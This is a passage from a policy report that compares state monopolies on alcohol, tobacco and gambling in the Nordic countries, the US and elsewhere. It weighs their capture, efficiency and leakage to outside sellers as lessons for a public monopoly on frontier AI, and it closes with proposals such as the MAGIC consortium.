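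Finland had already separated the owner from the regulator. The Prime Minister's Office manages the state's shares in Veikkaus, and the National Police Board supervises its games and marketing. This separation did not reduce the pressure from beneficiaries, because they lobbied ministers and parliament directly. The monopoly lost its best advocates when Finland cut the beneficiaries' link to gambling, and IMGL Magazine counts that loss among the reasons Finland is moving to licensing.

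### The Systembolaget bribes

Under Sweden's system of disinterested management, Systembolaget did not pay its managers to sell more. In the early 2000s, some suppliers got around this by paying the managers to do so.

Systembolaget considered a brand's sales when deciding whether to keep stocking it, so some suppliers bought large amounts of their own drinks, according to Just Drinks' *SWEDEN: Systembolaget scandal escalates*. Shop managers helped by buying a supplier's products and being reimbursed later. The wine supplier Vin-Trägårdh assigned points to each product and paid managers accordingly, The Local reported.

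By February 2006 prosecutors had charged 77 former Systembolaget employees and 15 people linked to suppliers over bribes of more than 1.2 million kronor, or roughly 16,000 kronor per employee, according to The Local's *Systembolaget managers fined* (2006). Some managers argued that an "unofficial policy" had allowed the payments, but the court convicted them. Two years later, another court convicted six employees of Vin & Sprit, which had given shop managers gifts worth 640,000 kronor, including holidays and hotel stays (The Local, *Six convicted over boozy bribes*, 2008). At the time of the bribes, the Swedish state owned both Vin & Sprit and the shops whose managers took them.

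Systembolaget dismissed about 50 managers. Courts fined those they convicted and ordered some to repay what they had received. The prime minister publicly supported the company's board, and the monopoly survived.

Systembolaget's monopoly probably made the bribes more worthwhile, because a supplier that loses its place in one private chain can try another, but Systembolaget had no competitors. But the bribes mainly promoted some suppliers' products at the expense of others', and nobody seems to have shown that Swedes drank more as a result. An AI access monopoly that chose which companies' models to offer would be a similarly valuable target for bribery, although a handful of large developers might get what they wanted through ordinary bargaining.

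### Why do the Nordic alcohol monopolies seem less driven by revenue?

One possible reason is that Nordic governments collect alcohol taxes separately, so the monopolies' managers are not responsible for raising that revenue. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan also taxes cigarettes separately from the dividends it receives. Nordic treasuries still lose tax revenue when people drink less.

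Keeping the seller out of rule-making seems to matter more than which ministry owns it. Systembolaget and Thailand's cigarette company both come under finance ministries. Alko comes under Finland's health ministry, yet it has lost much more of its monopoly than Systembolaget has.

The evidence for public scrutiny is stronger. Sweden prosecuted dozens of Systembolaget's managers, and Finnish health researchers openly attacked their government's alcohol plans in the press. In China, anti-smoking groups and the media have become more restrained since about 2017, because criticising the tobacco monopoly means criticising the government. European law also requires states to justify a monopoly by the harm it prevents. But Veikkaus's marketing grew even though it faced the same law and the same newspapers as Alko.

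The two Finnish companies differ most clearly in what happened to their profits. Alko's went into the general budget, and a minister held this up as the model for Veikkaus, according to Focus Gaming News' *Minister proposes transfer of Finnish gambling revenue to state budget*. Marionneau and Hellman note that gambling is also unusually profitable, because a game costs the same to run however much people stake. Veikkaus therefore had more money to distribute, and many organisations relied on that money. This explanation fits better than the choice of ministry does, though two companies in one country are too few to confirm it.

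The alcohol monopolies do look after their own interests. Alko's chief executive warned in 2016 that letting supermarkets sell stronger drinks would force Alko to close shops. The next year, Systembolaget wrote to the European Commission to oppose Finland's reform, drawing heavily on Alko's arguments. Both companies could truthfully say they were defending public health, but the same policies protected their market, so it is hard to tell how much each motive counted. Neither company would be a neutral judge of whether licensing could work as well.

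### Do private industries have less influence?

Private companies also capture governments, as British American Tobacco did when it helped to redesign Uzbekistan's cigarette tax. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) describes more recent cases. Slovenian members of parliament copied tobacco lobbyists' text into the notes to an amendment that delayed plain packaging by three years. Malaysia dropped a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards, and its deputy health minister admitted that the industry had lobbied successfully against it. Japanese embassies in at least seven countries promoted Japan Tobacco, but American officials similarly helped private companies by pressing Asian countries to open their cigarette markets.

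The table gives a rough comparison by combining Global Tobacco Index (2025) scores with The Examination's list of governments that have stakes in tobacco companies. For the index, anti-smoking groups answer 20 questions about industry interference in each of 100 countries, and a lower score is better.

| | State has a stake | No stake listed |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with scores | 14 | 86 |
| Median score | 66.5 | 57.5 |
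| Best score | 36 (Iran) | 14 (Brunei) |
| Worst score | 86 (Japan) | 98 (Dominican Republic) |
| Delayed or avoided a tobacco tax rise under industry pressure | 3 | 7 |

Industry interference is somewhat worse in countries where the state has a stake, but their scores overlap a great deal with those of other countries. Four of the five worst scores belong to countries with no stake listed, including Switzerland and the United States. On the questions about the industry's part in making policy, China and the Philippines share the worst score, though only China is listed as an owner. Egypt, also a listed owner, has one of the best scores on those questions.

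The gap in the medians may also exaggerate the effect of ownership. The questions cover conflicts of interest, such as officials who work for the industry, so a state with its own cigarette company starts at a disadvantage. Different groups score different countries, and the countries that own cigarette companies also differ from the others in wealth and politics. The scores do seem to measure something important, because across 30 countries, those with more interference tended to have weaker tobacco control and more smoking, according to *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*.

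FinChannel reports that Malan's research found no clear differences in health policy or disease between countries with large state tobacco holdings and those without. A foundation funded by Philip Morris commissioned the work, which is a reason for caution. The research also groups India, which has only a minority stake, with China, whose state company controls 96% of its market, so the results are some evidence about public ownership but very little about monopoly.

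## Were the monopolies inefficient?

Some monopolies were inefficient, but the evidence is mixed. Pennsylvania's liquor monopoly spent about twice as much to run a store as private retailers elsewhere, and it put many of its stores in poor locations. But two Nordic gambling monopolies had lower costs than licensed companies in Italy, and state liquor stores in Washington stocked more products than the typical private shop that replaced them.

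People can mean three things when they call a monopoly inefficient. It may spend more than it needs to on the same service. It may offer a worse service, with distant shops or few brands. Or it may sell less than people want to buy. Economists normally count those missing sales as a loss, but a monopoly with a mandate to limit harm should sell less. Distant shops are both a worse service and a way to reduce drinking, so whether they are a fault depends on how much harm they prevent.

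### Pennsylvania's stores

*Public Monopoly and Economic Efficiency* (Seim and Waldfogel, 2013) studied the Pennsylvania Liquor Control Board, which then had a monopoly on selling wine and spirits for drinking at home. At the start of 2005 it ran 621 stores, one for every 14,562 residents over 21. States with private shops had one for every 7,944. If Pennsylvania had followed the pattern in those states, it would have had about 1,531 stores.

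Each of Pennsylvania's state stores cost $1,110 a day to run, compared with an estimated $549 for a private store. About $400 of the difference was higher pay, and the rest was extra staff. The higher pay is mostly a transfer to workers rather than waste. The extra staff are a real cost, unless the stores needed them because of their size. The median liquor store in neighbouring states was less than two-thirds the size of Pennsylvania's.

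Seim and Waldfogel compared networks of stores with a model in which everyone uses the nearest store and buys less often the farther away it is. They estimated from daily sales that an extra kilometre of driving discourages buyers as much as adding 61 cents to the price of a bottle. They then worked out sales and benefits for other networks, keeping prices the same.

| Arrangement | Stores | Bottles sold a day | Total benefit a day |
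|---|---|---|---|
| Actual monopoly | 621 | 256,502 | $11.46m |
| Same number of stores in the best locations | 621 | 282,098 | $11.76m |
| Most profitable network | 492 | 269,985 | $11.69m |
| Network with the largest total benefit | 1,124 | 315,017 | $11.85m |
| Private shops, Pennsylvania's liquor tax | 1,290 | 301,172 | $11.60m |
| Private shops, average tax of private states | 1,527 | 303,192 | $11.50m |

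Total benefit here means what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, plus profit, liquor tax and workers' above-market pay. It excludes harm from drinking.

The table's figures imply that the monopoly spent about $2.69 on running stores for each bottle it sold. Private shops would spend $2.35 per bottle if there were 1,290 stores and $2.77 if there were 1,527. The monopoly's stores were expensive to run, but each sold far more bottles than a private shop would, so its cost per bottle was not unusually high.

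The monopoly had about a quarter more stores than would maximise profit, but only just over half as many as would maximise total benefit. Seim and Waldfogel therefore compare it to a profit-maximising firm that shares some of its profit with its staff. But if the state could not avoid paying $1,110 a day per store, total benefit would be highest with 566 stores, close to the actual number. In their working paper, *Public Monopoly and Economic Efficiency* (2010), they had judged the network closer to one that maximises total benefit.

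The store locations are harder to defend. Moving the same 621 stores to the best places would add about $300,000 a day in benefit, twice the gain from privatising at the current tax. Some of that gap may come from errors in the model. Politics seems to explain little of the gap, since districts whose representatives sat on the committee overseeing the board had at most a fraction of a store more than other districts. The board also served rural areas better than private owners would, since the nearest store to a fully rural area would be about six kilometres farther away if private owners chose the sites for the same number of stores.

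Whether Pennsylvania had too few stores depends on the harm from drinking, which the model leaves out. Private shops paying the current tax would sell 44,670 more bottles a day and add $145,000 in benefit, or about $3.25 per extra bottle. If an extra bottle does more harm than that, the smaller network is better. *One Markup to Rule Them All* (Miravete, Seim and Thurk, 2018) cites research estimating that drinking in Pennsylvania costs $24.29 per litre of pure alcohol, or $13.36 without lost productivity. At those rates, a standard bottle of vodka does $4.00 to $7.30 of harm and a bottle of wine $1.30 to $2.40. Limiting the number of stores therefore looks worthwhile for spirits but not for wine, though a higher tax could also have reduced spirits sales.

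### Pennsylvania's single markup

State law also set the board's pricing formula. In 2003–04 the board added 30% to the wholesale price of every product, then a handling fee of $1.20 for a standard bottle, and then an 18% tax. A standard bottle of vodka that cost the board $10 therefore sold for $16.76 before sales tax.

Miravete and colleagues used sales of 312 spirits in 454 local markets to estimate how buyers would respond to different markups. They also accounted for how distillers would change their wholesale prices in response, which many studies of taxation ignore.

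They found that a single markup of about 25% would have raised the most revenue, but only $1 million more over the two years than the 30% markup. Compared with the 25% markup, the 30% markup reduced the amount of pure alcohol sold by 7.4%. Pennsylvania thus reduced drinking at almost no cost to its treasury, although distillers' profits were about $12.6 million lower.

Setting a separate markup for each product could have raised $25.1 million more, or 9.8%. But people would then have bought 8.8% more pure alcohol, so not all of the forgone revenue was waste. If the board had instead set markups to benefit buyers, while still covering the estimated social cost of their drinking, buyers would have gained $32 million.

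The single markup favours poorer buyers. They tend to choose small bottles and cheap brands, whose sales fall relatively little when prices rise, so a board seeking more revenue would raise the prices of those products. People in the poorest fifth of markets paid 2.7% less for the products they chose than they would have under markups designed to raise revenue, while those in the richest fifth paid 0.4% more. The single markup also helped Jacquin, a Philadelphia distiller of cheap spirits, which earned $10.1 million rather than the $6.1 million it would have earned under the revenue-raising markups.

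Favouring cheap spirits is odd for a monopoly meant to limit harm, since many public health researchers want a minimum price for them. But the pricing law causes this problem, and a government could also create it by charging private shops a single percentage tax. In 2016 Pennsylvania let the board price its best-selling products more flexibly, though by 2018 the board had seldom done so.

### Prices and choice in Washington

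Washington privatised spirits sales in 2012, so researchers can observe private shops there instead of simulating them. Most of the new sellers were supermarkets, drugstores and large discount stores that already sold beer or wine. New licences generally required at least 10,000 square feet of floor space, which shut out most small shops.

Prices rose, probably because of new fees rather than larger retail margins. The state had marked up wholesale prices by 51.9%. The reform let retailers set their own markups but imposed a 10% fee on distributors and a 17% fee on retailers. Illanes and Moshary calculate that prices would have risen by 27% if the shops had kept the state's prices and passed on the new fees in full. They actually rose by about 15% in a sample of large chains and 9% in household shopping records. Excluding the fees, prices seem to have fallen by roughly a tenth.

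The price increases lasted. The Alcohol Research Group found that by 2014 a standard 750 ml bottle cost 15% more than before the reform, and a 1.75-litre bottle cost 4.7% more. By 2016 these prices had risen by a further 3.9% and 6.5% respectively, even though the distributors' fee fell by half in 2014, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The cheapest spirits rose in price by the largest percentage, which suggests that Washington, like Pennsylvania, had priced them low. Stockwell and colleagues assumed the opposite for Sweden, where they expected private shops to make the cheapest drinks cheaper. But average prices can rise while some stores still sell cheaply, and researchers quoted by the newspaper thought determined drinkers could still find low prices at stores such as Costco and Walmart.

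State stores had stocked about 1,300 spirits on average, and the typical chain store carried less than half as many. But the products missing from the sampled chains had brought in only 8.4% of the monopoly's revenue, so most buyers could probably still find what they wanted. Households in a shopping survey even bought a wider range of products after the reform, perhaps partly because more of them were buying spirits and a larger group of buyers tends to choose more brands.

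Illanes and Moshary's *Market Structure and Product Assortment* found that local competition among private shops did not lower prices but led shops to stock more products, so people bought more. The paper estimates that going from one local seller to two was worth $3.20 a month to consumers, but also raised the likelihood that a household drank heavily by 5.6 percentage points. A wider range can therefore both improve service and cause harm.

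It is unclear whether Washington's consumers gained overall. Illanes and Moshary preliminarily estimate that most lost, because higher prices outweighed shorter trips. But they admit that this is hard to reconcile with the rise in purchases, and the estimate relies on Seim and Waldfogel's estimates of how Pennsylvanians respond to price and distance. According to the Washington Office of Financial Management, supporters of the reform had argued that the state system held down public revenue. Revenue did not fall afterwards, but the new fees make that a poor test of how well the state had run its stores.

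### How much gambling monopolies pass on

For gambling, the closest comparison of costs is *Does the System Matter?* (Marionneau, Mandolesi and colleagues, 2022). It uses 2017 accounts to compare Finland's Veikkaus and Norway's Norsk Tipping with four companies that operated in Italy under state concessions, which work much like licences. It defines each company's surplus to society as the total it paid in taxes, licence fees, public dividends and contributions to good causes.

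The first three columns below are percentages of gross revenue, which consists mostly of players' losses. The last column is the share of gambling revenue that comes from lotteries and bingo.

| Company | Surplus to society | Operating costs | Payments to shops and agents | Lotteries and bingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veikkaus | 68.9% | 30.7% | 9% | 34% |
| Norsk Tipping | 65.9% | 33.4% | 10% | 55% |
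| Sisal | 61.2% | 37.4% | 14% | 9% |
| HBG Gaming | 58.6% | 41.2% | 35% | 3% |
| Gamenet | 55.0% | 43.7% | 31% | 0% |
| Snaitech | 52.5% | 42.2% | 31% | 0% |

The monopolies passed on more mainly because they paid less to the shops and agents that offered their games. Private profit explains almost none of the gap, since the Italian companies reported keeping at most 1.6% of gross revenue, though they may have moved some profit to subsidiaries. The monopolies didn't save money by advertising less, either. Norsk Tipping spent about 5% of its gross revenue on marketing, more than any of the Italian companies.

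Marionneau and colleagues suggest that the two systems look about equally effective if the jobs in Italy's shops count as a benefit. That is too generous to the Italian system, because those workers could be doing other work, and the paper notes a lack of evidence that gambling stimulates the wider economy more than other industries do.

A better reason for caution is that the companies sell different games. Lotteries are cheap to run, and Sisal, which has an exclusive concession for a national lottery, passed on more than the other three Italian companies in the sample. The sample also leaves out Italy's market leader because its data were not available.

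State control does not guarantee low costs. *On the efficiency of Nordic state-controlled gambling companies* (Nikkinen and Marionneau, 2021) found that Sweden's Svenska Spel passed on only 50.7% of its gross revenue, less than any of the Italian companies. Norway's Norsk Rikstoto and Sweden's ATG each had a national monopoly on pooled horse-race betting, but Norsk Rikstoto passed on 55% and ATG 68%. ATG's revenue was nearly four times as large, so size may matter more than exclusivity.

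The researchers warn against treating a high surplus as a sign of good policy, because the surplus depends on people gambling a lot. Veikkaus and Norsk Tipping passed on similar shares of their revenue, but Veikkaus took in €1.78 billion and Norsk Tipping €0.81 billion from populations of about the same size. Much of Veikkaus's extra revenue came from slot machines in shops and cafés. In *Nordic gambling companies are profitable, but at a cost* (2021), Nikkinen and Marionneau add that costs grow more slowly than revenue.

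A company that reduces gambling, as a harm-limiting mandate requires, can therefore look less efficient. Suppose it has fixed costs of €100 million and spends another 20 cents for every euro that players lose. If players lose €1 billion, its costs are €300 million and it can pass on 70% of what they lose. If new loss limits halve players' losses, its costs fall to €200 million and it can pass on only 60%.

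### Waste, restriction and new products

The clearest waste in these studies was in Pennsylvania, which put stores in poor locations and probably employed more staff than it needed. Pennsylvania and Washington limited the number of outlets at least partly on purpose, and Norway certainly reduced its slot machines on purpose. A government should judge those restrictions by the harm they prevent as well as the sales lost.

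None of this research measures how well a monopoly develops new products. The retailer has little effect on the vodka it sells, and distillers decide what new drinks to make. The studies are therefore more relevant to a monopoly on access to AI than to one that develops models. An access monopoly could also have high running costs or offer too few models, and users might notice a missing model much more than drinkers notice a missing brand.

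A development monopoly would have to create the product itself. It could avoid some duplicated spending, since rival companies often train similar models, just as the private shops in Seim and Waldfogel's study often open in the same neighbourhood. But rivals may also try different ideas, and a second attempt at a research problem can succeed where the first failed. Liquor stores offer no basis for estimating how much progress would be lost with only one developer, or for judging whether that loss would be a drawback or part of the purpose.

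## What happened when buyers could go to other sellers?

A monopoly's rules affect only what people buy from it. The Nordic alcohol monopolies have lost fairly little to foreign sellers, because buying alcohol abroad takes time and money. Gambling monopolies have had more trouble online. By 2021, sites outside Finland's monopoly had about 40% to 50% of the country's online gambling, and from 2027 Finland will let private companies compete legally in that market. Norway's monopoly has lost much less, so a monopoly can survive online, though probably only with active enforcement.

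### Why market share matters

Outside supply means sales that bypass a monopoly, such as cross-border shopping or gambling on foreign websites. The Nordic alcohol monopolies also share their markets with legal sellers, such as restaurants and grocers. The table, calculated from WHO figures, shows where Swedes and Finns got their alcohol in 2022.

| Source of alcohol | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
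| Monopoly shops | 70.3% | 33.5% |
| Other legal sellers in the country | about 14% | about 52% |
| Unrecorded, including travellers' imports | about 16% | about 14% |

The monopolies' share of recorded alcohol sales was 83.3% in Sweden and 39.0% in Finland. WHO at one point compares Finland's 39% with 70.3% for Sweden, which makes the gap look smaller than it is because the Swedish figure isn't a share of recorded sales alone. The monopoly's share of recorded sales was 49.7% in Norway in 2022 and 68% in Iceland in 2023. Finland's share has probably fallen since grocers began selling stronger drinks in June 2024.

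Suppose the Swedish and Finnish monopolies each shorten their opening hours and their sales fall by 10%. If customers buy nothing extra elsewhere, total drinking falls by 7.0% in Sweden and 3.4% in Finland. If they make up a quarter of the lost purchases at other sellers, the falls are 5.3% and 2.5%.

### Alcohol from abroad

Swedes' unrecorded alcohol comes mostly from shopping trips to Denmark and Germany. It amounted to 1.2 litres of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over in 2023, out of a total of 8.6. Finland's figures were almost the same, and Norway's unrecorded consumption was about half as large.

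The cost of travelling abroad to buy alcohol protects the monopoly. If a bottle of spirits is €8 cheaper in Germany and the journey costs €160, the trip saves money only for someone who brings back more than 20 bottles. People who want one bottle will buy it at home, while heavy drinkers and people who resell alcohol have the most to gain from travelling.

Online shops let people buy from other sellers without travelling. In 2019 Systembolaget sued a Danish online retailer and its Swedish parent company to stop them selling to Swedes. It won an injunction in a lower court, but Sweden's Supreme Court overturned it in July 2023, ruling that the customers were importing the drinks privately and that the company was not running a retail trade in Sweden. Systembolaget still runs the only shops in Sweden that sell stronger drinks, but Swedes can legally order the same drinks from abroad. In Iceland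 online sales have grown considerably, and lawyers dispute whether the monopoly's exclusive right covers them.

### What EU law removed and what it left

Sweden and Finland gave up their monopolies on importing, exporting and wholesaling alcohol when they joined the European Union. The European Commission considered that these monopolies distorted trade in the single market. A foreign winemaker can now use a private importer but still normally needs Systembolaget or Alko to get its wine into a shop.

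Article 37 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars a retail monopoly from discriminating against imports, either in its written rules or in its practical effects. The monopoly also may not restrict trade more than its health aim requires. A government that opens other sales channels can weaken its legal case for the monopoly on both points, especially if the new channels favour domestic producers.

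Sweden's farm sales caused a dispute out of proportion to their size. Since June 2025, small producers have been able to sell their own drinks where they make them. Visitors must first pay for a tour or lecture, and can then buy up to 0.7 litres of spirits and three litres of wine, beer or cider. WHO does not expect such small volumes to threaten public health, but it worries that the rule may indirectly discriminate against foreign producers, since a Swedish vineyard can now sell to visitors on site while a French one cannot open a shop in Sweden.

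The Swedish government thinks the limits are tight enough to satisfy EU law. Eurocare, an alliance of about 50 health and civil society groups, urged the Commission to reject the change. But Eurocare's *Position on Notification of the Draft Act amending the Alcohol Act* mostly defends the monopoly in general and does not explain how farm sales would end it. In Jönköping University's *Sweden's alcohol policy*, the business researcher Luigi Servadio calls farm sales the latest sign of weakening state control. Servadio's study covers 1855 to 1995, so this is more an interpretation than a finding.

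Norway has allowed farm sales since 2016 and still has its monopoly, though it is an imperfect precedent because it allows them only for drinks that its trade agreement with the EU does not cover. Finland, which is in the EU, lets small producers sell craft beer and berry wine of up to 12% alcohol, and its monopoly, Alko, also remains in place. Such exceptions do carry a legal risk, but experience so far does not suggest that a small one quickly ends a monopoly.

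Finland's grocery reforms have taken far more trade from its monopoly. In 2023 the government planned to let grocers sell fermented drinks of up to 8% alcohol, but not spirits-based drinks of the same strength, which it said would appeal more to underage girls. The Commission asked for evidence and warned that Finland could not cite girls' health if its real aim was to protect its domestic market. Parliament passed the change in 2024 anyway. The government also planned to study whether grocers could sell wine of up to 15%, though public support for wine in grocery shops fell from 54% in 2022 to 44% in 2024.

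Alko's small share is therefore mainly a result of Finnish legislation. Finns get no more of their alcohol from unrecorded sources than Swedes do.

### How Finland's gambling monopoly lost ground

Finland's *Government proposal to Parliament for legislation on a new gambling system* gives enough figures for a rough account of what happened to Veikkaus. The market totals are estimates by H2 Gambling Capital, a consultancy that does not disclose its methods and leaves out some black-market sites.

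| Annual revenue after winnings | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Veikkaus | €1.78bn | €1.03bn |
| Sellers outside the monopoly | about €0.2bn | about €0.5bn |
| Veikkaus's share | about 89% | 68% |

Veikkaus lost about €750 million in annual revenue while outside sellers gained roughly €250 million, so at most about a third of the lost revenue moved to them. Veikkaus had closed venues during the pandemic, removed about 45% of its slot machines between 2019 and 2023, and made players identify themselves. Its share fell partly because these restrictions worked.

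Finland's gambling monopoly, Veikkaus, did worse online. The country's competition authority estimated that it had 50% to 60% of online gambling in 2021, and the government that took office in 2023 put the figure close to 50%. Only about 5% to 6% of adults had used other sellers in the past year, but the authority found that they spent over €10,000 a year on gambling on average, compared with €340 for people who played only Veikkaus's games.

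The €10,000 figure may count stakes without subtracting winnings, or a few extreme survey answers may have inflated it. If 5.5% of adults lost the €520–590 million that the authority attributes to outside sellers, they lost about €2,400 each, which is still seven times €340. In 2022, 65% of the gamblers who contacted the national helpline played only on sites outside the monopoly, and 18% played only Veikkaus's games. A monopoly can keep most of its customers and still lose many of those at greatest risk.

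The share of Finns with moderate-risk or problem gambling rose from 3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2023, while Veikkaus's revenue fell by about 40%. Foreign sites may have contributed to this increase in harmful gambling, although the surveys found no significant rise in the share of people using them. Existing users may have gambled more, or online games in general may have become more harmful, as the proposal suggests.

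### Finland chooses licensing

A preliminary study in 2023 set out two main options for Finland: keep its gambling monopoly and act more firmly against outside sellers, or license private companies for online betting and casino games. The new government chose licensing. The team that drafted the law did not assess keeping the monopoly, according to *General information on the gambling system reform* from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health.

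The Finnish government's proposal accepts the usual argument for a single seller where players have no realistic alternative. But players who can easily reach foreign sites already face competing companies, whose games Finland cannot control. Licensing may then reduce harm by bringing the same gambling under Finnish rules, even if the licensed companies promote it more heavily.

Veikkaus will keep its monopoly on lotteries, pools and physical slot machines. Betting, online casino games, online slot machines and online bingo, which account for roughly 25% to 35% of its current revenue, will open to competition. Finland is ending the monopoly mainly on games that outside sellers were already supplying.

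Experts cited by the ministry think the reform could increase harm. It allows companies to market high-risk online games, and it sets no loss limit that applies across all companies. The draft also left out general blocks on payments and website access, which the government said it would consider after the new market opened.

Companies have been able to apply for Finnish gambling licences since 1 March 2026, and the market opens on 1 July 2027, according to *Finland's Gambling Act Reform* (2026), a guide by the law firm Borenius. The government first planned to open the market 18 months earlier. In late October, *Finland's Police Board Confirms First Gambling Licensees* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the authorities had granted 12 licences from 79 applications and rejected none. Veikkaus was not yet among the licensees. By 26 November they had granted 25 licences, according to iGB's *It probably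 won't grow* (2026). In the same article, the head of the gambling company Wildz Group says he expects the Finnish market to stay about the same size for five years.

### Sweden after its 2019 reform

Sweden's experience is the main reason to expect that licensing will bring a larger share of gambling under Finnish rules. The Finnish proposal cites estimates by the Swedish regulator, Spelinspektionen, that regulated gambling grew from 16.7 billion kronor in 2018 to 24.8 billion in 2019, while unregulated gambling fell from 6.7 billion to 2.0 billion. The regulated share of the market rose from 71% to 93%.

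Much of this change was probably in companies' legal status rather than in players' behaviour. When a foreign company obtained a Swedish licence, its existing players could enter the regulated market without switching companies. When the Finnish government drafted its proposal, 52 of the 63 companies with commercial Swedish licences were registered in Malta. The change still matters, because licensed companies have to follow Swedish rules.

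Total gambling also grew, by 3.4 billion kronor. Assuming the reform caused all of these changes, it reduced harm only if a krona lost on an unregulated site did at least 1.7 times as much harm as one lost on a regulated site. That is possible, since unregulated sites can ignore self-exclusion and loss limits, but nobody seems to have measured the ratio.

Spelinspektionen now reports a narrower figure, the regulated share of only the games open to competition. It was 86% in 2023 (Spelinspektionen, *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025*, 2026) and 84% in 2025 (SBC News, *Sweden's channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives*, 2026). The 2025 figure averages two estimates, 89% from player surveys and 78% from web traffic. Sweden had set a target of 90% (SBC News, *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation*, 2025).

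The 84% leaves out lotteries and other games that face little foreign competition, so it is not directly comparable with the 93% for 2019. Spelinspektionen's *Spelmarknaden, kvartalsstatistik år 2025* puts regulated revenue in 2025 at 28.2 billion kronor, including 18.4 billion from commercial online games and betting. If those games had a regulated share of 84%, unregulated sites took about 3.5 billion, and the regulated share of the whole market was about 89%. So Sweden has kept most of the gain it made in 2019.

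Gamblers who have excluded themselves are among the most likely to leave the regulated system. About 136,000 Swedes were on the national self-exclusion register in March 2026, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish report hails drop in problem gambling rates*. Surveys and helpline data suggest that around half of people who self-exclude keep gambling, often on unlicensed sites. Even under licensing, protections still push some vulnerable players out of the regulated system.

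The effect of licensing on gambling harm in Sweden and Denmark is unknown because neither reform had a comparison group. Swedish surveys found no material change in risky or problem gambling between 2018 and 2021. Denmark introduced licensing in 2012, and the regulated share of its online gambling rose from about 40% to 69% within a year. The Finnish proposal concludes that licensing does not seem to have increased harm in either country, but it also cites a Danish report that the number of people with gambling problems doubled between 2016 and 2021.

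### Paf, a public monopoly that sells abroad

Nearly a fifth of the gambling revenue that Veikkaus lost to other operators in 2023 went to another public monopoly, Paf. Paf is the gambling company of Åland, a self-governing Finnish archipelago with about 30,000 inhabitants. It has the exclusive right to offer online gambling and slot machines on the islands, while its subsidiaries compete under licence in Sweden, Spain and Latvia (Nikkinen, Pihkala and Marionneau, 2023, *Between offshore competition and a duopoly*).

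Paf also accepts online players from mainland Finland, where it has no licence. They accounted for €85 million of its €135 million in sales in 2021. Finnish law gave Veikkaus the exclusive right to offer gambling on the mainland but did not make it illegal to run a website that Finns could use. The law did forbid other companies to market gambling there, and Finland's Supreme Court ruled against Paf in 2005 for doing so. Paf says it has since stopped marketing there, though many Finns know the brand from its slot machines on Baltic ferries.

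Åland's gambling law, like Finland's, aims to prevent harm, and Paf introduced a loss limit before Veikkaus did. But Paf's profits pay for Åland's sports clubs and charities. In 2021 the company raised over €20 million for them, equal to about 5% of Åland's public budget, while most of the harm probably falls on players elsewhere. The officials and company representatives Nikkinen and colleagues interviewed on Åland all favoured expansion abroad. A national AI monopoly could similarly restrict its models at home and sell them freely to other countries, unless its mandate also covered exports.

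### When can a monopoly hold?

A monopoly keeps its customers when buying elsewhere would be worse for them than putting up with its restrictions, whether because of price, time, risk or quality. A monopoly on bulky goods has some protection because somebody has to carry or deliver them. A gambling site has no such protection, so even a mild restriction can send a determined player to another site. Lotteries are a partial exception because, although they are easy to sell online, a small rival cannot readily match a national jackpot.

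Governments can also make outside sellers harder to use. Norway, for example, restricted foreign gambling companies' advertising and payments to them. Sellers outside Finland's monopoly had 32% of the market in 2023, compared with about 12% for unlawful operators in Norway. Finland began blocking payments only in 2023, and only to companies that broke its marketing rules. Focus Gaming News cites estimates by BOS, a Swedish gambling industry body, that regulated operators have 91.5% of the market in Norway and 91% in Denmark. Norway's monopoly therefore appears to keep about as much gambling inside the regulated system as Denmark's licences do. BOS's estimate for Finland is 48%, but this seems to cover only online gambling, so it exaggerates Finland's gap with the other two countries.

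Norway's loss limits also suggest that many players do not leave even when they easily could. In a survey of Norsk Tipping customers, cited in the Finnish proposal, 10% of those who had reached the company's monthly limit said they had kept gambling with another operator. Among players at the highest risk of harm, the figure was 16%. The survey did not measure how much they spent with other operators, and a few heavy losers could account for most of that money.

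AI services reach their users online, so an access monopoly would be in a position closer to Veikkaus's than to Systembolaget's. People can also download open-weight models and run them themselves, in which case a government would have no payments to block.

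## What public monopolies on frontier AI have been proposed?

Two detailed proposals, MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI", would give one international body control over who may develop the most capable AI. A third would start a public project alongside the private companies and gradually absorb them. American politicians have shown more interest in public ownership of AI companies than in a monopoly, and public ownership would leave several companies competing. No government seems to have adopted any of these plans as of December 2026.

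Several of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but most people mean an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans are paid to do.

### MAGIC, the world's only developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most complete monopoly. States would sign a treaty creating a research consortium, MAGIC, and making it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10^24 arithmetic operations, and cloud computing companies would have to block larger runs. Member states would also track specialised AI training chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

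The consortium's mandate would be to make AI safe, even if progress was slow. It would first try to build models that it could prove safe and that were about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member countries would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be scientific results at first, such as medical discoveries. MAGIC could share these results with every member at almost no extra cost.

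The cap would have ruled out GPT-4, which was already on sale when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote. Training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies have since trained much larger models. Because the cap applies to training, they could presumably keep offering the models they already have, and MAGIC would then start well behind the companies it had replaced.

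The cap would also have to fall over time. A drink with 3.5% alcohol will be just as strong in ten years, so Sweden can leave the threshold for Systembolaget's monopoly where it is. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, after five years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that had once required 3.2 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap in response, which would bring smaller and smaller developers under the ban.

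*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds more detail in its recommendations to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Companies could train models between the cap and a lower threshold if they showed regulators that the risk was acceptable. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models from use. It would set both the cap and the lower threshold, so it would decide how much everyone else may train while running the only project exempt from the cap. China's tobacco administration similarly combines the roles of regulator and operator.

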